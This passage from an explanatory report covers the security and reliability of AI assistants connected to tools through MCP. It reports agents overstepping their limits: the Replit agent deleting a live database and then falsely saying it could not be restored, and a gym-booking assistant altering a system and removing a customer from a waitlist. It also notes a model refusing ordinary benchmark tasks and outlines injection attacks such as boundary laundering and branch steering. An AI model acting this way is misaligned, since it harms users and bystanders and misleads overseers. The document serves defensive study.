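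The table's figures also hold only if a retry is as likely to work as the first attempt. An outage may outlast both attempts, and a call in an outdated format will fail every time. If the check detects every failure but retries fix only half of them, the success rate for ten calls is again about 90%. The check is still useful because the assistant can stop and report the problem before it builds more steps on a failed one.

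### The invoice sent twice

Retrying can also do damage. Suppose the wholesale company connects an invoicing service, and the assistant calls its "send invoice" tool for order 2207. The service sends the invoice, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The client receives nothing, just as it would if the request had never reached the service. Retrying sends the customer a second invoice, and they may pay both. But if the request had been lost, the customer would get no invoice unless the client retried.

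The way out is to make the operation idempotent, which means that carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. Some operations already are. Setting a meeting's start time to ten o'clock is idempotent, while moving the meeting one hour later is not. A developer can make sending an invoice idempotent with a key, a unique label for the intended operation:

1. The application creates a key for this invoice and sends it with the request.
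2. The service sends the invoice and stores the key with the result.
3. The confirmation gets lost, so the application repeats the request with the same key.
4. The service finds the key in its records and returns the stored result without sending another invoice.

The key must stay the same on every attempt. If the model generated a new key for each call, the service would treat the retry as a new invoice, so it is safer for ordinary program code to create the key. Searching the sent invoices before retrying is a weaker alternative, because a slow first request may still go through after the search finds nothing.

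The NSA pointed out in May 2026 that MCP does not enforce idempotency. The protocol leaves this to the client's developers, who may implement it badly or overlook it. A server can mark a tool as idempotent in its tool list, but the mark is only a hint that the server may not follow.

In the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, the new version of Tasks lets a server answer a slow call with an identifier, which the client can use to check progress instead of retrying the call. This doesn't help if the answer containing the identifier is lost. The client can't find the identifier by requesting a list of its tasks, because the protocol's maintainers removed that request when they could not make it safe without sessions.

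The other change affects servers that need something from the user partway through a call, such as a confirmation. The server now returns a question for the user, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. Repeated calls are therefore a normal part of the protocol. A badly written server that sent the invoice before returning the question could send the invoice again when the client repeats the call.

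### Too many tools

Connecting more tools can make a model worse at using any of them, because every tool's description takes up space in the context and gives the model more to search through. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of five servers whose 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens before the conversation began. A model may also struggle to choose between tools with similar purposes, such as separate search tools for mail, documents and customer records, when a request is vague.

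Kamiński and colleagues tested how having many tools available affected MiniMax-M3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company MiniMax. With about eight tools, including all the necessary ones, the model completed 44.0% of 150 tasks. With all 1,168 tools in the context, it completed 36.0%. Each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so this is only modest evidence of a decline.

Similar tools caused little trouble. In a separate test of five models, the researchers added lookalikes with the same names from other servers to a small set of tools, and accuracy hardly changed. Across all their main tests, models called the right tool on the wrong server in only 0.2% of runs.

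One remedy is to search for tools on demand, so that the context contains only the descriptions likely to be useful. This can fail if the search misses a tool the task needs. When Kamiński and colleagues used a search program to pick the eight tools that best matched each task, the success rates of four models were 16 to 23 points lower than with a hand-picked set. The search found every necessary tool for only 48% of the tasks, and when it missed one, the models almost always failed. MiniMax-M3's success rate was 24.0% with eight searched tools, lower than with all 1,168, but rose to 36.7% with 32.

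In 2025, Anthropic reported the opposite result for an on-demand search feature that it sells. In its own tests with large collections of tools, the feature raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 79.5% to 88.1%. The results may differ because Anthropic let the model write its own searches during the task, so it could search again if something was missing, while Kamiński and colleagues' program searched once, using the wording of the original request.

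Another remedy is to have the model write a short program that makes several tool calls and returns only what the model needs, so most of the results never enter the context. To find customers with unpaid bills, for example, the program could read 5,000 records and return ten names. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (2025) described a task for which this would cut the tokens passing through the model from 150,000 to 2,000.

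The drawback is that the application must run code that a model wrote, which requires a secure sandbox. A mistake can also spread further before anyone sees it. A program that misreads a date could send reminders to hundreds of customers who have already paid, whereas a model making one call at a time might detect the problem after the first reply.

The MiniMax-M3 result suggests that at least some 2026 models still lose accuracy when they have too many tools. Kamiński and colleagues did not test the strongest models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is unclear how much accuracy the best models lose.

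### Results on tests with real servers

Models have become much better at using MCP servers. MCP-Atlas, a test from the AI data company Scale, has 1,000 tasks written by people, 36 real servers and 220 tools. Most tasks need three to six calls, often to several servers. When *MCP-Atlas* (2026) introduced the test, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 62.3% of the tasks. Scale's current results are far higher:

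| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% |

Some of the rise comes from changes to the test. In April 2026, Scale switched to a better automatic grader, began retrying calls that failed because of temporary faults, and gave models more room to finish. Opus 4.5 scores 69.8% under the new rules, so the improvement to 88.1% is still large.

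Scale divides each correct answer into separate facts and passes a model that earns at least 75% of the credit, so an answer missing one of four facts can pass. That may be good enough for a research summary, but an invoice with the wrong amount is useless even if the name, address and date are correct.

Other well-known tests began with models from 2025, and their first scores are now out of date. On MCP-Universe, GPT-5 led with 43.7%. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li et al., 2026) reported a best score of 38.6%, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, on its Toolathlon benchmark, whose 108 tasks take about 20 turns each. On MCPMark, which also measured consistency, GPT-5 completed 52.6% of tasks on a single try but only 33.9% on all four tries.

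Newer models are also inconsistent. Kamiński and colleagues gave 24 models 750 tasks, three times each. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, completed 58.9% of tasks on a single try and 51.2% on all three. If every task had the same 58.9% chance of success on each try, the model would have completed only about 20% all three times. It therefore mostly failed the same tasks each time, and few of them would probably have succeeded if rerun. However, the tests replayed recorded server responses, so they left out the temporary faults that retries are best at fixing.

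These scores understate what the models can do. The grader failed any run that took a route missing from the recordings. When people reviewed the results of another model, Qwen3.6-35B, they judged that about half of the runs marked as failures had succeeded. The effect of task length is probably more reliable than the scores. The average success rate across all 24 models fell from 39% for tasks needing one or two tools to 13% for those needing five or more.

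Some types of failure can do more harm than others. In Scale's analysis, models called no tool in 36.0% of failed tasks and stopped partway in 25.8%. An employee may notice these failures because they leave work undone. Wrong arguments accounted for 14.2% and can be worse, because the tool may then change the wrong record. These percentages are averages that include many weak models, so today's best models may fail in different proportions.

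Models rarely made destructive mistakes in Kamiński and colleagues' tests. When a forbidden tool was available, such as one that deleted data, models used it in 75 of 8,496 runs, or 0.9%. At that rate, a company whose assistant handled a hundred such tasks a day could expect it to use a forbidden tool about once a day.

### False reports

An assistant's closing summary is model output, and it can contradict the tool results in the context. If the summary says an email was sent when the call failed, the employee reading it has little reason to check. The application has a record of each server's reply, so it can reduce this risk by showing its own list of completed and failed calls next to the summary.

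OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports progress on a related problem, models' misleading claims about their own capabilities. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims 12.2% of the time, compared with 4.2% for its successor. These figures are only indirect evidence about false reports of success, because claiming to have a capability is different from claiming that a particular call worked.

The best-known case of a false report came after an AI agent deleted a live database. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that makes programming tools. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything, but the agent ran commands that deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

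According to Lemkin, the agent then said that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered them. Relying on the agent's answer could have made a temporary loss permanent.

The freeze was only an instruction in the agent's context, and the agent still had permission to change the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, a similar mistake during development would destroy only test data.

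### The gym waiting list

An agent can also do what the user asked in a way the user would not have accepted. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a case, first reported by ABC News, in which a person asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

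The directorate called this specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal through a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intent. The user had not approved the removal. A list of successful calls would not have revealed the problem, because every call did what it was supposed to do. Checking the result against the request would also have missed it if the user had asked only for a place in the class.

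The directorate advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review the agents' actions, especially when those actions could affect others. Newer models may need less correction. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better at asking a question when the answer could change the outcome, and that it waits for a reply before consequential decisions.

OpenAI also tested models on computer tasks it had chosen because they tended to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 22.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 11.5%, and GPT-6 Astra in 2.4%. In another test, OpenAI gave models hacking tasks that were difficult or impossible to complete within the permitted limits. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked something outside those limits 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

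These are large improvements, although OpenAI designed the tests and ran them on its rivals' models itself. OpenAI chose unusually difficult cases, so the 2.4% is probably higher than the rate in ordinary office work, but unwanted actions still occur.

### When an error is also a breach

The gym case is hard to classify as either an accident or an attack. The user apparently meant no harm, and nobody had planted instructions. But someone without the authority to change the waiting list changed it, so the other customer lost a place. For the gym, that is a security breach, and a malicious person could have exploited the same weakness in the booking system.

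Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues argue in *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) that such cases are typical of MCP, where the boundary between model errors and security breaches "dissolves". They describe how each can lead to the other. An attacker might plant a document that causes a model to misjudge its permissions and delete a database. Or, with no attacker involved, a model might make up a value for a tool call and so send private data to a public log.

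The argument is convincing about consequences, because private data in a public log are exposed however they got there. Gaire and colleagues therefore recommend analysing the two risks together by looking at what information reaches the model and what the model is allowed to do.

They overstate how new the overlap between security and safety is. They write that the two are distinct in traditional software, but Asana's bug could have exposed one customer's data to another without an attacker or a mistake by a model.

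A company also needs to know which cause it is dealing with, because the fixes differ. An idempotency key prevents a duplicate invoice after a timeout, but it doesn't stop an email from leading the assistant to invoice the wrong customer. If the assistant writes to the wrong company because it confused two similar names, correcting the address book may be enough. If a planted instruction caused the mistake, the company has to find the message and check whether other employees' assistants have read it too. To tell these two cases apart, it needs a record of both the call and what was in the model's context when it produced the call.

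## Limits enforced outside the model

Training and filters make a model less likely to follow planted instructions, but nobody can guarantee it never will. A safer design assumes that the model may be misled and uses ordinary software to limit what it can do. In the office example, the model might output a call that sends the customer list to a stranger, but the call does no harm if the program that receives it refuses to carry it out. The same limit also works when the model simply makes a mistake.

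### Six kinds of limit

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A connector or a model-written program opening other files or using the network | Misuse of anything the sandbox permits |
| List of permitted destinations | Data going to unlisted addresses | Data leaving through a listed service |
| Gateway that checks each call | Calls that break a rule, such as mail to an unknown recipient | Harmful calls that fit the rules |
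| Read-only access | Deleted meetings and altered records | Theft of data through another connection |
| Logs | Nothing directly, but they help a company discover and investigate harm | Damage done before anyone looks |
| Reversible actions | Permanent damage, if somebody notices in time | Leaked data, which nobody can call back |

A sandbox would suit the wholesale company's database server, a downloaded program that could otherwise read the employee's files. But a sandbox that allows outgoing mail won't stop a plausible email containing stolen data, as Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. Sandboxes also take work to maintain because each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

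A list of permitted destinations has to cover web requests as well as email, and it may still miss some leaks. One of the ReLeak attacks sent Copilot's data out through Bing, which Microsoft's own list would probably have included.

A gateway can apply finer rules. It could compare an email's recipient with the meeting's guest list, or refuse every database call during a scheduling task. But if the rules allow mail to the supplier, the gateway can't easily check whether a private note about prices belongs in the message. Some vendors build similar controls into their products. TechInformed reports that Google Cloud's remote MCP servers include access controls and audit logs, and that GitHub lets organisations switch MCP off for users of its Copilot assistant.

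Making actions reversible reduces the need to check them in advance. In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can edit a project's files without a check, because programmers can review the changes and restore earlier versions. A calendar could also keep earlier versions. Nobody can unsend an email, but a mail server could hold each one for ten minutes so that an employee can cancel it.

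### CaMeL on the office request

A gateway usually has no record of where the contents of a call came from. CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, tracks this with capabilities, which are labels that record a piece of data's source and who may read it.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the system works. It builds on Willison's own "dual LLM" proposal of 2023, which divides an assistant between two models. One plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text. The other, the quarantined model, reads untrusted text but can't use tools. CaMeL would handle the request to move the supplier's meeting roughly as follows:

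1. The planning model receives the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails or calendar entries. It writes a short program that finds the meeting, fetches the supplier's last message, extracts the proposed time, moves the meeting and emails the supplier.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It stores the meeting and the message where the planning model can't see them, and labels both.
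3. The quarantined model reads the message and returns a date and time. If the message also contains an instruction to look up customer records, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model can't add one.
4. The interpreter labels the new time as untrusted because it came from the supplier's message.
5. Before moving the meeting, the interpreter checks the company's rules. They might accept a time from an outsider if that outsider is a guest at the meeting.
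6. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the recipient and the text. An address from the company's own address book passes. If the address came from the supplier's message, the interpreter asks the employee to approve it.

Separating the models would not be enough without the labels. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of a plan that reads a user's private notes and an outsider's email, asks the quarantined model to draft a reply from both, and sends the reply. An instruction planted in the email can lead the quarantined model to quote the notes in the draft, which the plan then sends to the attacker. With labels, the draft counts as private because the notes are private, so a check can block it.

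CaMeL can't verify that the supplier's proposed time is true. It also treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description could still mislead the planning model. A company that uses CaMeL with MCP therefore still has to vet the MCP servers it connects to.

### Results and costs

An early version of CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, according to Tallam and Miller. Newer models complete more, but CaMeL still lowers their completion rates considerably. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, each running CaMeL, and had a main agent delegate work to the others. They also used AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about managing industrial equipment. The table shows the share of tasks that four of the models completed when nobody attacked.

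| Model | AgentDojo tasks, without CaMeL | AgentDojo tasks, with CaMeL | Industrial tasks, without CaMeL | Industrial tasks, with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 75.9% | 55.4% |

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, possibly because it associated them with security tests, so its figures there cover only the other 45. The margins of error are six to eleven points, but the two newest models clearly lost less than the older ones on AgentDojo.

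CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2% across five models. Most of that reduction came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. However, these were fixed attacks, and an adaptive attacker might do better.

The few attacks that still worked exploited the system's division into several agents. One agent's program put text from a web page into its instructions to another agent, whose planning model then treated the text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They stopped it by passing instructions and data between agents separately, which reduced GPT-5.5's score on the AgentDojo tasks from 73.2% to 66.0%.

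These tests understate how much the full system reduces task completion, because the researchers ran CaMeL without any rules about who may receive which data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on such rules halved the number of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system of the same name, reports that CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59 but let some attacks through. Its developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

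CaMeL also costs more to run because it uses more tokens. With GPT-4o, the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Someone also has to write and maintain the rules for each tool.

### Tracking information flow

CaMeL is one of several systems that apply information-flow control, a method that dates from the 1970s, to AI agents. The software labels every piece of data and works out a label for anything derived from it. If *z* derives from *x* and *y*, its label is

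ℓ_*z* = ℓ_*x* ⊔ ℓ_*y*,

where ⊔ combines two labels into one at least as restrictive as either. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Cal may read one document and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses such labels. Unlike CaMeL, which writes its whole plan in advance, FIDES chooses one step at a time. It hides untrusted tool results from the planning model, which can get a restricted answer about them, such as a date or a yes or no, from a quarantined model. The planning model may also read the hidden text in full, but its context then counts as untrusted and it can't take important actions without approval.

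With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under the same rules, it completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o than a basic agent did, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. The basic agent completed fewer tasks because it read everything directly, so its context soon became untrusted. With the rules switched off, FIDES's extra machinery reduced its performance by 6.3%.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on FIDES, later measured how often a person would have to step in. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because they tested a protected agent with no human help against an unprotected one that could act freely, whereas real products usually ask a person before important actions. The team built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the planning model is given the rules and plans to avoid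 breaking them. The table gives results for o3-mini on AgentDojo.

| Agent | Approvals needed across all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every important action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Adds labels and asks only when a call breaks a rule | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Labels can therefore save people work as well as block attacks. The security of all four agents depends on people rejecting harmful calls when asked to approve them, and the researchers assumed that people would always do so.

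Labelling software can also contain mistakes. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss information revealed when something does not happen. Suppose a program changes a public note if a customer's balance is low. Anyone who sees the note unchanged can infer that the balance is not low, but CaMeL still labels the note public. An attacker would probably find this hard to exploit, because the model that writes the program never reads the attacker's text.

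Garby and colleagues built a system with a computer-checked proof that its labels track such flows correctly. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent built on the system completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its rules and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

Such defences reduce task completion more in weaker models, and removing checks to recover the lost tasks allows some attacks to succeed again. *CapLite* (2026) describes a defence for small models in which one component checks that sensitive values, such as a recipient, do not come from untrusted text. Removing that component raised the share of ordinary tasks completed by 5.6 percentage points, but 106 of 7,432 attacks then succeeded.

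### Human approval

A person asked to approve an action can catch problems that no rule covers, such as a meeting moved to a public holiday. Approval works best when requests are rare, show exactly what will happen and concern something the person understands. Frequent requests lead to consent fatigue, in which people approve without reading.

The best figures on user approval come from Claude Code, which in its manual mode asks before it runs most commands. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

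To test people's attention, Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught only six that the classifier missed. Real users may be more careful, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default.

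The classifier is also a model and can fail. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

An attentive person may still approve a harmful tool call if they see only a summary. For example, the office assistant might ask, "Send the new meeting time to the supplier?" If the model wrote that sentence, the planted instruction that changed the email could also have changed the summary. An accurate summary might still omit a second recipient or a page of private notes below the greeting. Showing the full text doesn't help if the harmful part is out of view, as in the WhatsApp demonstration.

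Ordinary code should therefore build the approval request from the tool call itself and show the full recipient list and text. Kolluri and colleagues suggest also showing where the data came from. A warning that the recipient's address came from an outsider's email would show the employee which detail most needs checking. Added detail makes each request slower to read, so the software also has to send fewer of them.

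### The NSA's recommendations

On 20 May 2026, the NSA (2026) released guidance for organisations that use MCP. The table matches its main recommendations to the failures they address.

| Recommendation | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Choose maintained connectors and audit their code | Abandoned or malicious packages |
| Keep tools for public data apart from tools for sensitive data | Dangerous combinations of connections |
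| Send outgoing traffic through a filter that permits only specific addresses | Exfiltration |
| Check every value in a call against its expected format, range and purpose | Command injection and wrong arguments |
| Run each tool in a sandbox and deny access it does not need | Hijacked connectors and excessive permissions |
| Sign messages and give them an expiry time | Altered, replayed or duplicated messages |
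| Treat each tool's output as untrusted before passing it on | Planted instructions that spread from one tool to the next |
| Log every call with its exact values and the identities involved | Attacks and errors that nobody notices or can explain |
| Keep an inventory of connectors and install security fixes | Known flaws in old versions |
| Scan the network for MCP servers | Servers that staff installed without permission or left open |

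Most of this advice is standard practice for any business software, so a company's existing security staff could carry out much of it. The sandbox and the outgoing filter work regardless of how the model behaves. The NSA's advice to scan tool output for forbidden keywords and signs of injection is harder to follow, because adaptive attackers can get past such filters. Signatures also offer limited protection, because a misled model can produce a harmful call that the client then signs correctly.

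The NSA warns that MCP security proxies, which are a type of gateway, "remain limited and are still maturing", and advises caution when they handle sensitive data. The contents of every call may pass through a gateway, so a flaw in it could expose data from all of a company's connections at once. The July revision of MCP has since made gateways easier to build, but individual products may still be unreliable. The outgoing filter doesn't depend on these new products. One option the NSA names is Squid, a general-purpose web proxy that companies have used for decades.

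### Tasks that depend on what a document says

The main objection to strict separation is that it prevents an assistant from doing tasks whose next step depends on what a document says. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls would complete it whatever the data contained. "Complete the tasks due today on my to-do list" is data-dependent, because nobody can choose the tools before reading the list.

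Moving the supplier's meeting fits a fixed plan only if the email contains a simple answer. If the email says the supplier can come on Thursday only after an order has shipped, the assistant needs to check the order, but CaMeL's program may have no step for that. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the tasks CaMeL lost failed this way. A fixed plan can also continue when it should stop. In some of the industrial tasks, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, which the main program then used.

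One solution is to plan for more possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer screen, where almost every step depends on what appears. The planning model wrote programs with about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. These agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models working without such limits.

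Attackers can't add steps to such a program, but they can influence which branch it takes, an attack Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their examples, a web advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The program had a branch for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and opened the attacker's site.

Prudentia instead lets the user approve the document. Suppose an email lists ten tasks that each require an important action. An agent that treats the email as untrusted must ask for approval ten times. Prudentia can ask the user once whether to trust the email, then do all ten. This reduces consent fatigue, but much more depends on that one decision. The user has to see everything the model will read, including any text that the mail program normally hides.

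Other researchers accept the loss of flexibility. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers from companies and universities, including IBM, Google and Microsoft. They say their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, but consider this "a valuable trade-off between agent utility and security". This trade-off is easier to accept for an assistant that handles the same few requests every day than for one meant to handle unexpected requests.

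For some tasks, the sensitive value has to come from the document. If an employee asks the assistant to pay a new supplier's invoice, the account number comes from the invoice, where a fraudster could have put their own. Labels can mark the number as untrusted but can't show whether it is correct. The company would have to confirm it another way, for example by calling the supplier on a phone number it already had.

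## The case for starting with one connection and expanding gradually

The wholesale company could connect its calendar, mailbox and customer database on the same day. Or it could connect one, watch how the assistant behaves and then decide about the next. The argument for going gradually has five premises:

1. Each connection gives attackers another way in and adds another way for the assistant to fail.
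2. The number of possible harmful paths can grow faster than the number of connections.
3. A fault is easier to trace when only one thing has changed.
4. Early mistakes cost less when the assistant's access is narrow and its actions are reversible.
5. Connecting everything at once does not bring enough extra benefit to outweigh these drawbacks.

The premises about attacks and paths support having few connections. They don't by themselves support adding connections gradually, because a company that ends up with all three has the same paths however quickly it adds them. The case for expanding gradually depends on the other premises and on the company being willing to stop if a stage goes badly.

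### Whether more connections mean more risk

Maloyan and Namiot tested agents with up to five servers, one of them hostile. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when the hostile server was the only one, 58.4% with two servers, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. The models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date. But each test had only one hostile server, so the increase probably came from what the other connections let the attacker do.

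A smaller test found a much weaker effect. Zong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-SafetyBench*, gave GPT-4.1 a set of 53 financial tasks, each with an attack built in. When they raised the number of servers from two to four, successful attacks rose from 23 to 25 and completed tasks from 13 to 16. Differences of two or three cases could easily be due to chance.

Extra tools can even make attacks less likely to succeed. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools to an agent's list in *GatewayBench*. With GPT-5.1 and gateways that showed the model every tool, the success rate of attacks through poisoned tools fell from 51.5% to 40.6%. The added tools only returned errors, so they gave the attacker no new data to steal and no new way to send data out.

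The number of paths for stealing data varies just as much. The office assistant's three connections create twelve when used together and two when used separately, while five read-only sources with no way to send data out create none. The premises about attacks and paths therefore hold for some connections but barely apply to others.

### Tracing faults and limiting early mistakes

Suppose the company connects the calendar, mailbox and database at the same time, and a week later the assistant starts giving suppliers the wrong times. There are seven possible causes: any one of the connections, any pair of them, or all three. If the company had connected the database last, after testing the other two together, only the four causes that involve the database would remain, and disconnecting it would test all four at once.

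Adding one connection at a time helps locate a fault only if nothing else has changed. Suppliers replace their models and server operators change their tools without asking anyone, so the company has to record the version of each. Connecting everything at once and disconnecting one system at a time when a fault appears is a reasonable way to find a fault that keeps recurring, but not one that happens once a month. It is also too late if something has already been stolen.

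Starting with one connection assumes that early mistakes will do little harm. This holds for calendar changes, which an employee can undo, but not for leaks. Read-only access is therefore a safe start only if the assistant also has no way to send out what it reads. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly proposes standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse, and permissions that adjust to the risk in fields such as healthcare.

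A company that wants to start with read-only access may also have to switch off most of a server's tools. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a study by Stein, who monitored 177,436 MCP tools between November 2024 and February 2026. The share that can change outside systems rose from 27% to 65% over that period.

Whether the benefit of connecting everything at once outweighs the risk depends on the company. Suppose all three connections together would save 20 employees an extra hour each per week, and going gradually delays this by 12 weeks. The company would lose 240 hours of savings, worth $12,000 at $50 an hour. Going gradually would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a $600,000 breach by two percentage points. The company can estimate the hours fairly well but has no good way to estimate how much going gradually would reduce the chance of a breach, so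 this premise is the weakest of the five.

### What six cyber security agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published the guidance that contains the purchasing-agent scenario. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", and to keep reassessing them as threats change. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

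The guidance recommends what it calls progressive deployment for agents. Organisations should increase an agent's access and independence in phases, and use restricted interfaces or sandboxes to limit what it can do. They should evaluate it continuously to decide when to expand its role and when to take access away after a failure. The stated aim is to limit the initial risk until the people using the agent understand its limitations.

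Other advice in the same section makes gradual expansion more practical. By default, an agent should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. It should not be able to write to its own logs. Organisations should model likely threats before they deploy an agent, and test in advance how they would detect and contain one that an attacker had taken over. Elsewhere, the agencies advise developers to make sure an agent approved for low-risk work cannot move on to riskier work by itself.

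The agencies also say in their introduction that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The online summary from the Australian directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026) repeats the limit to low-risk tasks. Taken literally, this advice would keep the assistant out of the customer database however well the earlier stages went.

The agencies' advice is based on expert judgement, and they cite no trial that compares gradual adoption with the alternative. They recommend expanding access and autonomy in phases, but they don't say how long a phase should last or how many failures should end it, and they never recommend adding one connection at a time. Their agreement is still useful evidence because they investigate real breaches, but it doesn't show how much safer the gradual approach is.

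### Evidence from hospitals and software companies

No published trial appears to have compared connecting an AI assistant to tools and data gradually with connecting it to everything at once. In an article for the World Economic Forum, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology complains that controlled comparisons of AI agents are rare. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of software.

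Hospitals face a similar choice when they replace their electronic records. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another* (Miake-Lye, Cogan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 40 publications on such changes, most of which only described what had happened. Performance often dipped at first and then recovered. In one health system, safety reports about children's medication rose fivefold and took three months to return to normal. This pattern supports keeping the stakes low early on, but it doesn't establish that a gradual change makes the dip smaller.

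Intermountain Healthcare, a large American health system, used both approaches. According to *Looking Behind the Curtain*, it introduced new software in ten regions at different times, but replaced all the old systems at once within each region. Researchers compared regions that had switched with sites that had not. They were measuring the effect of the software, not of the staging, but the comparison was possible only because the rollout was staged. The wholesaler could make a similar comparison by giving the assistant to half its staff first.

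Expanding gradually also has drawbacks. *Implementation of an Electronic Medication Management System in a large tertiary hospital* reports that phasing in prescribing software takes longer, interrupts work and leaves patients' records split between paper and screen. Changing everything at once needs more testing and a larger support team. The hospital avoided split records by starting each new patient on the new system and keeping existing patients on paper. An office could similarly give the assistant whole tasks of one kind, instead of some of the steps in every task.

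Some software companies have adopted staged releases after outages without them. CrowdStrike's *PIR Executive Summary* (2024) says the security company decided to send updates to a small group of systems first after a worldwide outage in July 2024. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had two global outages in late 2025. It now releases changes to its settings gradually and reverses them automatically if something breaks. Cloudflare says a repeat of the fault behind the November outage would reach only a small percentage of traffic.

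That is the company's own estimate, but it is plausible because a fault that crashes websites is obvious within minutes. A stolen customer list, however, may not set off any alarm. Both companies also roll out changes gradually across machines or customers, while the argument here is for adding connections gradually.

### Objections

A single mailbox can be more dangerous than five read-only sources, because it contains private data, receives messages from outsiders, and can send data out. A company should therefore add one risky ability at a time, rather than one connection at a time. It could connect five internal archives at once if outsiders can't write to them and the assistant can't send anything out, then enable the mailbox's abilities in stages.

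Another objection is that much of an assistant's value comes from using several connections together. Moving the supplier's meeting requires both the calendar and the mailbox, and some tasks in *MCP-Atlas* require several servers. A company that tries each connection alone might decide that the assistant is of little use and give up before trying the combination that would have justified the expense.

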